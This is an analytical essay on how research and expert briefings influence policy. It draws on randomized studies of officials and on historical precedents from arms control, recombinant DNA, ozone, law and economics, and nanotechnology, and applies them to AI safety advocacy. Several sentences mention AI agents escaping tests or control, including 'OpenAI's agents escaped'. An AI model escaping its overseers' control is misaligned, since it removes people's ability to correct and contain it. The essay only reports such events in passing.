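The best evidence that research can change both a policy and support for it comes from Brazil. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with a national association of municipalities at its convention for newly elected and re-elected mayors. They studied 1,818 of the mayors who attended, all from municipalities with 5,000 to 100,000 inhabitants. They invited 881 of these mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. The presenter explained what several trials had found and showed a template.

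Only 37.9% of the invited mayors came. Younger mayors and those with degrees were more likely to attend, so a simple comparison between those who came and those who stayed away would have been misleading. The researchers instead compared everyone they had invited with everyone they had not, and adjusted for attendance:

effect of attending = difference between invited and uninvited ÷ difference in attendance

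When interviewers telephoned the town halls 15 to 24 months later, 31.7% of respondents in the uninvited group reported using reminders. Attending the session raised the chance of using them by an estimated 10.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3 points, so the true effect could be close to zero or close to 20 points. The invitation raised the chance by only about four points because just over a third of the invited mayors attended.

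In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues offered 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, the results of studies on programmes for young children. Officials were willing to give up lottery tickets worth about $36 on average to see a result, and usually moved their estimates towards it. They gave more weight to larger studies, but not as much extra weight as would be statistically optimal. About a quarter did not change their estimates.

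The researchers chose reminder letters partly because the letters are cheap, easy to send and uncontroversial. A trusted organisation hosted the session, and the researchers accept that a recommendation without any research behind it might have worked as well. A mayor could simply order the letters, whereas a member of Congress convinced by an AI briefing still needs a majority to pass legislation.

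### How officials weigh uncertain evidence

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, studied the step between seeing evidence and acting on it. They questioned government officials, aid workers and researchers, mostly at workshops run by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Participants first estimated how well a development programme would work and how sure they were. They then saw new results and estimated again. Vivalt and Coville compared the answers with those of an ideal reasoner who follows Bayes' theorem, the rule that LessWrong's members admire:

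new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate)

k = variance of old estimate ÷ (variance of old estimate + variance of study result)

Variance measures uncertainty. Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school attendance by 3 points, with a variance of 1, and a study finds 5. If the study is precise, with a variance of 0.25, then k, the weight given to the study, is 0.8 and the new estimate is 4.6. If the study is imprecise, with a variance of 4, then k is 0.2 and the new estimate is 3.4. An official who ignores precision might revise the estimate to 4 in both cases.

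Participants paid too little attention to how precise a result was, and changed their expectations more in response to good news than bad. Together, these habits could lead them to expect an effect almost 10% larger than an ideal reasoner would, with 95% ranges that were 31% too narrow. Officials began with higher expectations than researchers and were surer of them, though they knew less about the programmes. Participants did better when they saw the number of people in a study instead of a statistical range, which is an easy change for anyone who writes briefings. Only 162 of the 526 eligible workshop attendees took part, mainly because the interviewers had to catch them during breaks.

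### How much of this applies to AI?

These effects would probably not be the same size for extinction risk. Mayors could look at trials in which other governments had sent the letters and measured the money collected. No one can run such a trial on superintelligence, and there are no past cases to count, so a forecast of extinction has no sample size. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 exercise, the two camps' forecasts were about 20% and 0.1%. An official who averaged them would get about 10%, which is far from both forecasts.

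AI policies are also harder to adopt. Nobody lobbies against tax reminders, but a licensing requirement or a ban could cost some of the world's richest companies a great deal. Zelizer doubts that a one-page report would change a US senator's mind about a subject as prominent as Obama's health law. But AI was much less familiar in 2023 than it is now, and few politicians had taken a public position on it. A briefing may well have changed more minds then, because people who are unsure of their initial views should change them more when they hear something new.

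Narrower questions about AI are closer to the ones in the experiments. Researchers can measure whether a chatbot helps a novice in a laboratory, or whether an agent can break out of a test, and report the result with a margin of error. The findings from Brazil and the development banks give some reason to expect officials to respond to such evidence, though they may treat a weak study much like a strong one.

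### Who was heard on AI?

Research on officials and AI has so far mostly examined what officials heard and wrote. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed six hearings on AI that Blumenthal's Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. The dominant ideas were that AI would bring enormous benefits, that its development was inevitable, and that American companies were defending American values against China, which Leach calls "AI nationalism". Leach argues that senators adopted these ideas from the technology industry, and that this made strict rules seem impossible or unpatriotic.

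In one persuasive example, Altman said at the first hearing that AI might one day help to cure cancer, but that current systems could not. At the second, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without the qualification. In a weaker example, Leach quotes both an Nvidia executive and Senator Cory Booker comparing AI to a genie that nobody can put back in its bottle. But Booker said it two hearings before the executive did, so he cannot have picked it up from that testimony.

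The industry's share of the witnesses depends on who counts as industry. Leach writes that it supplied ten of sixteen participants, but the paper's table lists 21 people. The table places eight of them, or 38%, solely in the technology industry. It links another five to the industry in other ways, such as past employment, which brings the total to 13, or 62%. The 13 include Yoshua Bengio, a university professor who had called for a pause in AI development, and William Saunders, who had left OpenAI.

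This overlap helps explain why some critics say industry dominated Congress while others say AI safety advocates captured it. At least four of the witnesses, Altman, Amodei, Bengio and Russell, signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and Altman and Amodei also ran AI companies. Russell gave the hearings' highest estimate of AI's benefits, at least $14 quadrillion. Critics of the industry and critics of effective altruism can both cite Amodei as an example, the first because he runs an AI company and the second because he warns of catastrophe.

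Blumenthal partly agreed with both sides, since he wanted licences but thought a pause was impossible. The hearings cannot show who persuaded him, because senators choose their witnesses and may invite people who already agree with them. Leach also did not study the closed Insight Forums or the work of fellows, which critics of the safety advocates believe had the most influence.

State governments give a different impression. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, found that 31 American states had set up committees on AI, 18 of which had published reports. The reports consistently gave more weight to benefits than to risks, and their discussion of risks was brief and vague. If safety advocates had captured American politics in general, the reports would probably have given risks more attention. But committee members negotiate what a report says, so it may not show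 what they privately fear. The reports also appear to predate the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Amram's count of worried members of Congress suggests more concern about risk, though public statements may not reflect what politicians believe either.

### How half can agree when few have changed their minds

A campaign's success rate is weak evidence of its effect. Suppose an advocate emails 400 lawmakers to offer a briefing on AI, and the 100 who accept are already more worried than the 300 who don't.

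| Lawmakers | Number | Would sign a statement if simply asked | Sign after a briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the meeting | 100 | 42 | 50 |
| Ignore or decline it | 300 | 15 | No briefing |

The advocate can truthfully report that 50 of the 100 lawmakers she briefed signed, about the same rate as ControlAI's in Britain. But 42 of them would have signed anyway, so the briefings changed eight decisions, an effect of eight percentage points. If she compared her 50% with the 5% of other lawmakers who would sign, she would estimate the effect at 45 points, more than five times its real size. A campaign in which only 10% signed after a briefing would have a slightly larger effect than hers, ten points, if nobody would have signed without one.

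If she briefed a random 50 of the 100 and sent the rest only the statement, on average 25 in the first group and 21 in the second would sign. But a gap of four people could easily arise by chance. She would need about 600 willing lawmakers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an eight-point effect, but the House of Commons has only 650 members and Congress has 535.

### A study that would measure the effect

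Zelizer's design offers a way around the shortage of lawmakers, because each of his legislators supplied 16 observations instead of one. A university team could recruit 600 legislators from several American states and choose eight AI bills in each state, covering subjects such as outside audits, incident reports and deepfakes. Every legislator would receive a one-page summary of all eight bills and a personal briefing on two randomly chosen ones. That would give 1,200 legislator-bill pairs with a briefing and 3,600 without. If legislators cosponsored about 8% of the bills they weren't briefed on, the team could reliably detect an increase of about three percentage points.

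The team could also randomize who gives each briefing and what it covers. Half the legislators would hear from a nonpartisan member of the legislature's staff and half from an advocate. Within each half, some briefings would cover only familiar dangers such as hacking, and others would also explain loss of control. This would test the disagreement between cautious advocates and Soares, though the team could be sure only of larger differences. The team should also leave some chambers without briefings, because legislators talk to one another.

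The team would publish its plan in advance, then track cosponsorship, amendments and votes for at least a year. It would also ask legislators to estimate the probability of events whose outcomes will soon be known, such as whether a company will report another escaped agent within 12 months. Scoring these estimates would show whether the briefings had made legislators better informed or only more alarmed. A campaign group like ControlAI can't meet every lawmaker at once, so it could choose the order at random and lose very little.

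Measuring the effect of fellows would require a separate trial. When two offices wanted the same fellow and the fellow was happy with either, Horizon could choose between the offices by lottery. Horizon places too few fellows to supply enough cases alone, so the trial would have to include other fellowships and run for years. Researchers who did not know which offices had won would then compare the offices' AI bills, amendments and questions at hearings. The offices that lost would have wanted a fellow just as much, so a difference too large to be chance would be due to the fellows.

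## How does this compare with earlier cases of experts shaping policy?

Experiments can test whether a briefing wins a cosponsor, but not whether experts can bring about a treaty over 20 years. Evidence on such long-term influence comes from history, which offers few cases and hardly any control groups. People can also easily pick a flattering precedent. McCray (2013), in *Regulating Nanotechnology Via Analogy, Pt. 1*, recounts the historian Bruce Mazlish's view that an analogy is both a model that helps people anticipate what is coming and a myth that comforts them because it is familiar.

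AI safety advocates have studied several precedents. MIRI's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015) introduced a 67-page study by Katja Grace, who examined whether biologists had really averted a danger at a famous 1975 meeting. Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, looked at the failures of early nanotechnology advocates and at the conservative legal movement. He later led Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance.

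### Nuclear arms control

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons began in early 1939, before any existed, when the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues not to publish measurements that might help German scientists produce a nuclear chain reaction. A team in Paris published anyway. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* counts the episode among only six that somewhat resemble AI development. That summer Szilard helped Albert Einstein write a letter warning President Roosevelt about a possible German bomb, and the letter helped start the American effort to build one. Critics of AI safety now argue that warnings about AI have similarly sped up its development.

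After the war, many of the scientists who had built the bomb campaigned to control it. Some founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which later introduced the Doomsday Clock. An American plan to put atomic energy under international control failed at the United Nations in 1946. From 1957, the Pugwash conferences brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, cites Pugwash and the Clock as signs of how closely scientists' worries have shaped the study of existential risk.

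The idea that eventually reached a treaty was narrower, and it ran against common sense. Strategists at RAND, Harvard and MIT argued that defending a country against missiles could make nuclear war more likely:

1. Each side holds back because the other could retaliate even after a surprise attack.
2. A defence too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles left to a country that had been hit first.
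3. In a crisis, the defended side would therefore be tempted to strike first. Its rival, expecting this, would build more missiles or fire sooner.
4. Both sides are safer if neither has much of a defence.

Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, argues that leaders depended on such theories because there had been no nuclear war to learn from. According to Adler's list, quoted in a blogger's reading notes, *Adler* (2008), the experts helped prepare the negotiating agenda, proposed ways to verify each side's compliance, and passed their ideas on to the Soviet Union. Some also took office, including Henry Kissinger, who had attended Pugwash meetings and arms control seminars before he became President Nixon's national security adviser.

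In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each country to two defended sites with 100 interceptors per site. A second agreement, signed the same day, froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, and both arsenals kept growing. Neither agreement brought the disarmament the scientists had earlier hoped for. The United States left the treaty in 2002.

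Adler gives the experts much of the credit, but other factors also weighed against missile defences. They were expensive and easy to overwhelm, people who lived near proposed sites protested, and in 1969 an attempt to stop the programme failed in the Senate on a tied vote. The theory is better at explaining why leaders saw sense in a treaty limiting these defences than why they signed one when they did.

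An EA Forum post also called *The emergence of cooperation* describes Adler's experts as "in many ways similar to the EA community". It credits the article to the psychiatrist Alfred Adler instead of Emanuel Adler. The two groups do have some similarities, since both had to assess a risk without past cases to count, and RAND was involved with both. Private donors mattered in the earlier case too. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for the first Pugwash meeting, and the Ford Foundation supported university research.

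The physicists who built the atomic bomb had a standing that the forum writers lacked, because everyone knew they had built it and that it worked. Nuclear weapons were also easier to monitor than AI, since each superpower could count the other's launchers by satellite. Inspectors could find large AI data centres the same way, but they would struggle to tell from outside what anyone was training there.

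### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some feared an altered microbe could escape from a laboratory and spread a new disease. In July 1974, a committee led by Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, asked colleagues around the world to suspend the riskiest experiments, and they did. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, on the California coast, to decide whether to resume.

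They agreed to sort experiments by estimated risk and require stricter precautions for the riskier ones, such as sealed laboratories or bacteria too weak to survive outside the lab. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of American biomedical research, turned this scheme into federal guidelines in June 1976. Congress considered several bills on the subject but passed none.

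The scientists were partly self-interested. According to Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference*, Berg recalled that they acknowledged risks in other people's experiments but not in their own. One of them warned that doing nothing would bring a public backlash and legislation. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021), a paper on AI policy, cites the view that the scientists' commitment to open discussion stimulated public interest and informed policymakers. Journalists attended, but few other non-scientists took part. In Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), one participant recalls being one of only four non-scientists.

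The Asilomar organisers also left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings. Marken adds in *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* that people learned from Asilomar to equate safety with physical containment. That approach is little help with organisms that people mean to release, such as genetically modified crops.

AI researchers have copied this case openly. In January 2017 many of them met at Asilomar and drew up the Asilomar AI Principles, which several thousand researchers signed, according to Belfield. Anthropic modelled the "AI safety levels" in its 2023 policy on laboratory biosafety levels, which also require stricter precautions for greater dangers.

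The two cases differ most in enforcement. NIH could withdraw a biologist's grant, whereas AI companies raise their own money. Biologists also settled much of their dispute by experiment. Within a few years they had good evidence that the bacteria they usually worked with would not survive outside the lab, and NIH began to relax its rules.

The Center on Long-Term Risk finds that self-governance is more likely when a risk is obvious, the field is small, respected scientists support restraint and the government seems ready to step in. By the summer of 2023, AI met most of these conditions, and AI companies promised to test their models. But unlike Berg's colleagues, who had stopped their experiments, the companies kept training their models.

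### The ozone layer and the climate

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, drift up into the stratosphere. Radiation there breaks them apart, and the chlorine they release destroys the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Rowland publicly demanded a ban on CFCs in spray cans. Grundmann (2002) writes in *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists* that many of Rowland's colleagues considered him an extremist in the 1970s and early 1980s.

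The United States banned spray cans that used chlorofluorocarbons in 1977, and a worldwide treaty, the Montreal Protocol, followed in September 1987. Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, drew on more than 35 interviews and credits a network of atmospheric scientists and concerned officials with much of the treaty's timing and strictness. He argues that the network's most important achievement was influencing the American government and DuPont, the largest producer, which changed the situation for everyone else. UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart based on his work, includes Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator. Some of Haas's experts were therefore running the policy as well as advising on it, which makes their influence look greater than outside advisers could expect.

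In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, Benedick (2005) told the Senate how uncertain the science had been before the protocol was signed. Thirty years of records showed no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, and the models predicted no global loss for at least another 20 years at existing emissions. In 1985 British scientists reported that early-spring ozone over Antarctica was about 40% lower than in the 1960s, but most researchers treated this as an anomaly. Firm evidence against CFCs came after the signing. Governments then replaced partial cuts with a phase-out and expanded the list of controlled chemicals from eight to more than 90.

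Benedick nevertheless considers international scientific consensus essential to the treaty. Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, disagrees because scientists still had no agreed explanation of the ozone losses when governments signed. He instead stresses commercial factors. Five firms in four countries dominated production, substitutes were becoming available at low cost, and American producers, already restricted at home, wanted the same rules for their European rivals. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, also treats companies as central. Some were close to governments on the European side too. Benedick's team once came across an official European negotiating instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French producer.

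Benedick and Grundmann can both be partly right. Scientists had agreed on how to measure ozone, though not on what was depleting it, so each new reading could advance the debate. AI researchers can measure how long a task an AI agent can complete or how often it deceives a tester, but they have not agreed on which result would show that extinction had become more likely. The break-in at Hugging Face alarmed lawmakers much as the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole had, but it gave them no comparable number to track each year.

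The public understood the ozone problem in simpler terms than scientists did. The "hole" was a seasonal thinning of the ozone layer, but the image was so powerful that many Americans came to think of global warming as part of it.

Climate scientists reached much firmer agreement but had much less effect on policy. Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988, based partly on the ozone model. Its scientists estimated that stabilising the climate would require cutting carbon dioxide emissions by more than 60%. At Kyoto in 1997, the industrial countries promised cuts of about 5%, and the United States never ratified the agreement.

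In 2002 Grundmann explained this by arguing that the IPCC's pursuit of consensus had discouraged outspoken scientists like Rowland and left public debate to sceptics, and that American newspapers had paid too little attention. His own figures undercut the claim about newspapers. Around the Kyoto meeting he found 53 reports on the greenhouse effect in the *New York Times* and 50 in a leading German newspaper, yet only Germany joined the treaty. He also rejected the idea that ozone had simply been the easier problem, but by 2018 he accepted something close to it, calling ozone a "tame" problem with a clear solution and climate a "wicked" one that governments can only manage. The later explanation is better, because factories could replace CFCs far more easily than whole economies could replace fossil fuels.

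AI looks like ozone in that half a dozen companies build most of the strongest models. But it looks more like climate in that those companies have no harmless substitute to sell, governments expect great wealth from the technology, and nobody agrees on a safe level. A scientific panel of the kind Bommasani wants could tell officials what researchers agree on, but the IPCC's history gives little reason to think they would then act. Benedick proposed such a panel for climate in 1987. Some officials hostile to environmental rules supported it, expecting it to give governments more control over the science.

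### Economics lessons for judges

Law and economics is the best-measured case. The movement held that judges should weigh the costs, benefits and incentives that their rulings create. By this reasoning, for example, a company is careless only if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the harm multiplied by the chance of that harm. Lawyers regarded such reasoning as fringe in the 1960s but as ordinary by the 1980s.

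Henry Manne, a law professor, helped spread the use of economics in law by founding a two-week economics course for federal judges in 1976. Businesses and conservative foundations paid for it. Manne once asked eleven large corporations for $10,000 each in a letter that stressed antitrust law, and all eleven gave. Judges stayed at a beach hotel, could bring their families, and heard lectures from economists as different as Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson. By 1990 about 40% of federal judges had attended, including the future Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who praised the teaching.

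Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, tested whether the course changed rulings. They had about 200,000 appeal decisions and a million criminal sentences. Judges who chose to attend differed from those who never did, so the researchers compared attenders with one another:

effect = change in a judge's rulings after the course − change over the same period among judges who attended at other times

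The comparison is fair if the timing of a judge's attendance did not depend on whether their views were already changing. This is plausible because Manne took applicants in the order they applied and for years had more than he could accept. Courts also assign most cases at random, so judges in the same court should have received similar cases.

| Outcome | Estimated change after the course |
|---|---|
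| Economic language in appeal opinions | +0.3 standard deviations |
| Votes against labour and environmental agencies | +16 to 17 percentage points |
| Prison sentences, all crimes | +6 points |
| Prison sentences, crimes other than drug offences | +8 points |

These are large effects for two weeks of teaching, but the effect on agencies is less certain. Judges' votes had already begun to shift in the three years before they attended, so some may have signed up because their views were changing. That earlier shift doesn't appear in some versions of the analysis. The effect on agencies disappears when the analysis gives equal weight to each case instead of each year of a judge's votes. The study also measures effects only in the first few years after the course.

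Ash and colleagues roughly estimated how much the course contributed to the overall rise in conservative voting. Their lowest figure was a five-point rise in conservative votes on economic cases among judges who attended. Since 40% of judges attended, that equals a two-point rise across all judges. Conservative voting rose by about 20 points over the period, so the course might account for a tenth of the rise.

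The judges took in only part of what economists know. They used more economic concepts in their opinions but no more statistics, and possibly fewer. They also sent more people to prison, although the course hardly dealt with criminal law and economists had argued for fines as well as deterrence. Ash and colleagues think the teaching persuaded the judges because it came from respected academics who followed the rules of their discipline, regardless of who was paying.

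Manne's seminars for judges are the closest parallel to the donors' side of AI policy. A few funders with strong views paid for a service that busy officials wanted, as Horizon's funders do. Reporters soon asked about the funding, and in January 1980 the *Washington Post* wrote about corporations paying for the seminars. But Manne's donors could expect gentler antitrust rulings, while Open Philanthropy paid for work that often led to proposals for stricter rules on companies, including one in which its main donor held shares.

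The comparison fails partly because a member of Congress, unlike a judge or the mayors in Brazil, cannot act alone. Manne's lecturers also taught mainstream ideas from an established discipline, and no comparable textbook exists on superintelligence.

### Nanotechnology

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined "assemblers", molecular machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. He warned that they might copy themselves uncontrollably and consume all living things, a danger that became known as "grey goo". Drexler co-founded the Foresight Institute to prepare for the technology, and many of the Extropians who later discussed superintelligence read his work. He later worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford.

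Drexler's ideas reached Congress early, when he testified before a Senate subcommittee led by Al Gore in June 1992. But when the government began to spend heavily on nanotechnology in 2000, most of the money went to chemists, physicists and materials scientists doing much simpler work. They had good reason not to want taxpayers to associate it with grey goo.

Richard Smalley, who won the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, led the criticism of Drexler. He argued that a machine placing atoms one at a time would need "fingers" that were too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to release the atoms. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes already build complex molecules. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and cannot make most of what Drexler had promised. In December 2003 a chemistry magazine published their exchange, in which Smalley accused Drexler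 of frightening children.

President Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act that same week. The House of Representatives had wanted a study of whether "molecular manufacturing", Drexler's subject, was feasible. The final act instead required a study of "molecular self-assembly", which chemists already practised. It also required a study of responsible development, covering self-replicating machines and the use of nanotechnology in developing AI. In 2006 a committee of the National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what Drexler's approach might achieve. Policy reflected little of his warning apart from such studies.

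Stix and Maas argue that the quarrel reduced the field to a caricature and wasted a chance to interest politicians in responsible development. But to present a united front, Smalley would have had to support precautions against something he thought chemically impossible. The two men disagreed about the facts, and Smalley's side had the laboratories and the grants.

The nanotechnology debate began more like AI safety than any other case did. In both, people outside the established science argued from first principles that a machine nobody had built could destroy humanity. The two have since diverged, because anyone can now use a capable AI system but nobody has built the general-purpose assembler Drexler described. Among famous scientists, Smalley dismissed Drexler, while Hinton joined the people warning about AI. Drexler also never had a donor as large as Open Philanthropy.

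### Two forecasts made from history

Two earlier papers used some of these cases to judge AI experts' prospects of shaping policy. Belfield used the nuclear strategists as a model and correctly predicted in 2020 that AI would become a more partisan subject and that experts would keep their access to officials. Bommasani contrasts Vice President Kamala Harris's 2023 remarks about "threats to humanity as a whole" with Vance's speech in Paris to show how far the politics moved.

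Belfield's prediction that credibility was unlikely to change radically proved less accurate. Hinton's and Bengio's warnings greatly raised the standing of the safety argument, and the collapse of FTX damaged the reputation of effective altruism. Belfield also thought that the scarcity of skilled staff gave them power over their employers. In 2018, after some 3,000 employees protested, Google announced that it would not renew a Pentagon contract. But Belfield suspected that people who favoured working with armed forces might prove better organised, and in 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons.

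In 2021, Stix and Maas feared that experts on present harms and experts on future dangers would miss a "closing window of opportunity" while competing for attention. They proposed an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from constitutional law for people agreeing on what to do while disagreeing about why. Such an agreement suits disputes that can't be settled soon but are holding up something urgent.

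The two groups instead argued more loudly after the pause letter of 2023. Stix and Maas had recommended agreeing on what to do without having to agree on why. Even the 2023 statement on extinction was close to the reverse, because its signatories shared a concern but left open what to do about it. The list that Larsen and Narayanan published with colleagues in 2025 is much closer to what Stix and Maas recommended, and so is California's SB 53.

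Later events fit the idea of a policy window least well. The window opened wide in 2023, narrowed in 2024 and 2025, and opened again after OpenAI's agents escaped. Belfield had partly allowed for this, since he thought new breakthroughs might keep posing new problems. Division has also done the experts less harm than Stix and Maas feared, because the safety advocates won their first institutes during the quarrel. Adler describes the arms controllers as divided too, into several factions that shared some ground against common rivals.

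### Which case is nearest?

| Case | Where the idea began | Expert agreement when officials acted | Money and industry ties | Agreed measurement | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Web forums, with some older academic roots | Low on extinction, higher on testing | Few donors, close ties to AI companies | None for extinction risk | Testing institutes, reporting laws, voluntary promises |
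| Arms control | Bomb scientists, then strategists | Substantial, though in factions | Military contracts and foundations | Launchers, but not the risk of war | 1972 treaty, abandoned in 2002 |
| Recombinant DNA | Leading biologists | High on procedure, low on risk | Mostly government grants | None at first, laboratory tests later | Federal guidelines, 1976 |
| Ozone | University chemists | Partial in 1987, high soon after | Governments and some industry money | Ozone levels | Binding treaty, strengthened repeatedly |
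| Climate | University and government scientists | High on the cause | Mostly governments | Temperature and carbon dioxide | Weak or voluntary targets |
| Law and economics | Economists and law professors | High on basic theory, disputed in law | Business and conservative foundations | Not a warning of danger | Changed rulings |
| Nanotechnology | A popular book and its readers | Low, with leading chemists opposed | Few donors, critics held the grants | None | Research funding and a few studies |

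Until 2022, the earlier case most like AI safety was nanotechnology. The two fields had similar kinds of founders and overlapping readers, and their warnings had led to very little policy. That resemblance ended when working AI systems arrived and leading scientists began to support AI safety.

Since 2023, arms control has been the closest earlier case. In both cases, experts reason about a catastrophe that has never happened, and a country that restrains itself worries that its rival will not. The experts have also moved between universities, RAND and government in similar ways. The law and economics movement better shows what a few donors can achieve by teaching officials, but the judges it taught did not need a foreign power to agree with them.

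AI policy still differs from arms control in two ways. The arms control strategists advised two governments that already owned the weapons and could order their own generals to stop, whereas private companies build the strongest AI models and raise money by promising to build stronger ones. The strategists also won a treaty only after they had something specific to limit and a way to count it. The plans for a "verified slowdown" that Larsen and others were promoting in 2026 are an attempt to find something in AI that can be limited and counted in the same way.
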